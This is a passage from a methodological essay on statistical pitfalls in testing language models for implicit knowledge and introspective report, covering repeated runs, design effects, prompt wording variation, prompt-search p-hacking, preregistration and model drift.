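Selecting individual trials causes the same problem. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* explains that some trials fall into the lowest visibility category only because of noise in the ratings. Lederman and Mahowald looked for traces of injected concepts in trials where their models had denied an injection. If the models chose their words partly at random, they may have been nearly as likely to say "yes" in some of those trials. Running each trial many times would show which injections a model almost always denies.

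### Returning a model to the same state

Classifying 100 strings gives a person 100 more chances to think about the grammar before the interview. If the interview comes first, its questions may reveal what to look for. Psychologists can vary the order of the tests between people, but whichever test a person takes second may still be affected by the first.

An examiner can give the same model both a direct and an indirect test without either affecting the other, because answering questions does not change the model's weights. After fine-tuning the model on a grammar, the examiner can give each test in a new conversation, and the model does not forget anything in between. If the model learned from examples in its prompt, the examiner can save the conversation at the end of the learning phase and continue it separately with each test. Each question can also have its own conversation, so that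 the model cannot pick up hints from earlier questions.

Re-testing from a reset requires a set-up with no hidden memory. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) recommends using a programming interface, because chat websites may carry information between conversations. Researchers' own software may also store replies and return them when a question is repeated, making the model look more consistent than it is. A reset also cannot stop a direct question from prompting a new analysis in the same conversation.

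### Runs are not participants

Running the same test 50 times on one model is not the same as testing 50 people. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that answers from separate conversations may be independent samples of what one model tends to write. But they all come from the same weights and training, whereas people differ in what they have learned and how. Ma and Xu's 15 runs can therefore show how consistently o3-mini answered their questions, but not how other models would answer.

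At a temperature of 0, repeated runs may not be separate samples. The model always chooses the most probable token, so in theory it gives the same answer every time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that in practice, tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change one token and then everything after it. This variation has little to do with what the model knows. Answers vary more at a higher temperature, but repeating a question only improves the estimate of each answer's probability. For a one-word answer, an examiner with access to the model's probabilities could read that probability from a single run.

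Treating repeated answers as independent can produce very misleading results. Suppose a model knows nothing about a grammar but always gives the same arbitrary answer to each of 40 two-choice questions. An examiner asks each question 50 times and analyses the 2,000 answers as if they were separate evidence. If the model gets just 21 of the 40 questions right by luck, it scores 1,050, well above the 1,038 needed for significance at the 5% level. The chance of getting at least 21 right, and so of a false positive, is 44% instead of the intended 5%.

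Survey researchers use the design effect to measure how much information repetition wastes. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives the formula as

DEFF = 1 + ρ(n − 1),

where n is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. If n is 50 and ρ is 0.8, the design effect is 40.2, and 2,000 answers are worth only about 50 independent ones. A test with 50 independent questions would detect 60% accuracy only about a third of the time. The benefits of re-testing therefore depend mainly on having many different questions. An artificial grammar makes this fairly easy, since a program can generate new strings.

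Conclusions about models in general require testing many models, just as human studies need many participants. *GYROval* reports that with only 11 to 20 models, a test at the 5% level can give false positives 8–12% of the time. Lin advises treating comparisons of fewer than five models as descriptions of those models only. Fine-tuning several copies of one model on different examples would show whether the result depends on a single training run, but the copies would still share everything the original model had learned.

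### Wordings are a sample too

If an examiner words 2,000 questions the same way, an odd effect of that wording can influence every answer. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, show how large this problem can be. They had language models play shoppers, who read a customer's message and said whether they would be interested in the product. They used a language model to write 50 messages asking for sneakers, split these into two groups, and tested whether the shoppers preferred one group. Both groups described the same product, but in some set-ups standard statistical tests found a difference more than 80% of the time. Changing the wording tended to shift many shoppers' answers in the same direction, so adding shoppers made the false difference look more certain.

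Their solution is to calculate the difference for each pair of wordings, then average the differences. A program repeatedly reverses the signs of randomly chosen differences to see how often chance alone produces an average as large. This method kept the false positive rate near 5%.

They then compared messages about sneakers and boots. For a Mistral model with 14 billion weights playing 50 shoppers, the new test detected a preference 49% of the time with 5 wordings asked 20 times each. With 20 wordings asked 5 times each, also 100 answers, it detected one every time. Part of this gain comes from the test itself, because five differences have only 32 possible patterns of signs, so the smallest exact two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. The test presumably reached 49% only because the program sampled the patterns at random. An exact version at the 5% level needs at least six wordings.

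Lin recommends a statistical model with random effects for questions and sessions. An examiner can add wordings and write the log odds of a right answer as

log(p/(1 − p)) = m + a(question) + b(wording) + c(session).

Here m is the overall level, which is zero if a model guesses on two-choice questions. The other terms let performance vary by question, wording and session. The analysis estimates how much performance varies across each of these and increases the uncertainty about m accordingly. With only a few wordings, it cannot estimate the variation between them well.

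### Searching for a wording that works

If an examiner tries 100 independent wordings on a model with nothing to report, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, five will succeed on average. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%.

Real wordings resemble each other, which lowers this probability, but the expected number of false positives is still five.

An examiner who hopes to find implicit knowledge can make the opposite mistake by trying awareness tests until the model fails one. If the model can report the knowledge and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten independent tests will miss it. Vadillo and colleagues warn that such a search makes false negatives more likely.

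A simple correction for testing 100 wordings is to divide the 5% threshold by 100. With 20 questions per wording, a model would need 18 right answers to pass, and one with 60% accuracy would get that many only 0.4% of the time. With 2,000 independent questions per wording, the same model would pass almost every time, so strict corrections are practical when tests are large. Researchers can also develop the questions with one set of wordings and test the conclusion on an unused set.

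Pre-registration is less effective for experiments on models than for experiments on people. A psychologist can't normally collect the data before registering the study, but a researcher can run a model privately until a prompt gives the desired result and then register that prompt. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers register the experiment and run it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

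They tested this with 11 set-ups, 20 models and two tasks with no real effect to find. When a set-up produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next in 17 of 23 cases on the first task and 32 of 44 on the second. On the second task, a false effect meant choosing the second of two days at least 53% of the time over 100 items. A model that guessed would do this in about 31% of tests, so most false effects would disappear on the next model by chance. Testing on another model is still useful protection, but this result does not show that prompts which mislead one model usually fail on another.

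Waiting for a new model doesn't help if the claim is about a particular one. The examiner could instead register the questions and analysis, then have a program generate a new grammar at random and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on it. Nobody could have tuned the prompts to that grammar in advance.

None of these methods covers wordings that nobody has tried. If 100 wordings chosen at random from a large collection all fail, the examiner can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the collection would work. But this estimate doesn't apply to wordings outside the collection. A collection of polite paraphrases, for example, would not have included the slang prompt that ended one model's denials in Blandfort and Pawar's study.

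### Models that change between tests

Resetting a model only works if the model has not changed. Companies run most leading models on their own computers and can change them without telling users. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which the company keeps the model but changes things like its safety filters or default settings, from product drift, in which the company replaces or removes the model. Drift may partly explain why Shin got different results from two OpenAI models three weeks apart.

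If an examiner gives the indirect test in March and the direct test in June, a change to the model in between could create a false dissociation or hide a real one. Mixing the two tests in random order over the same few days makes this much less likely. The examiner can also repeat a fixed set of questions at intervals and compare the answers statistically, as *Model Equality Testing* (2024) proposes. That study found that some companies' versions of open models differed more from the original than a different model did. A change too small for the comparison to detect could still affect the result, so the safest choice is an open model that the examiner can download and keep.
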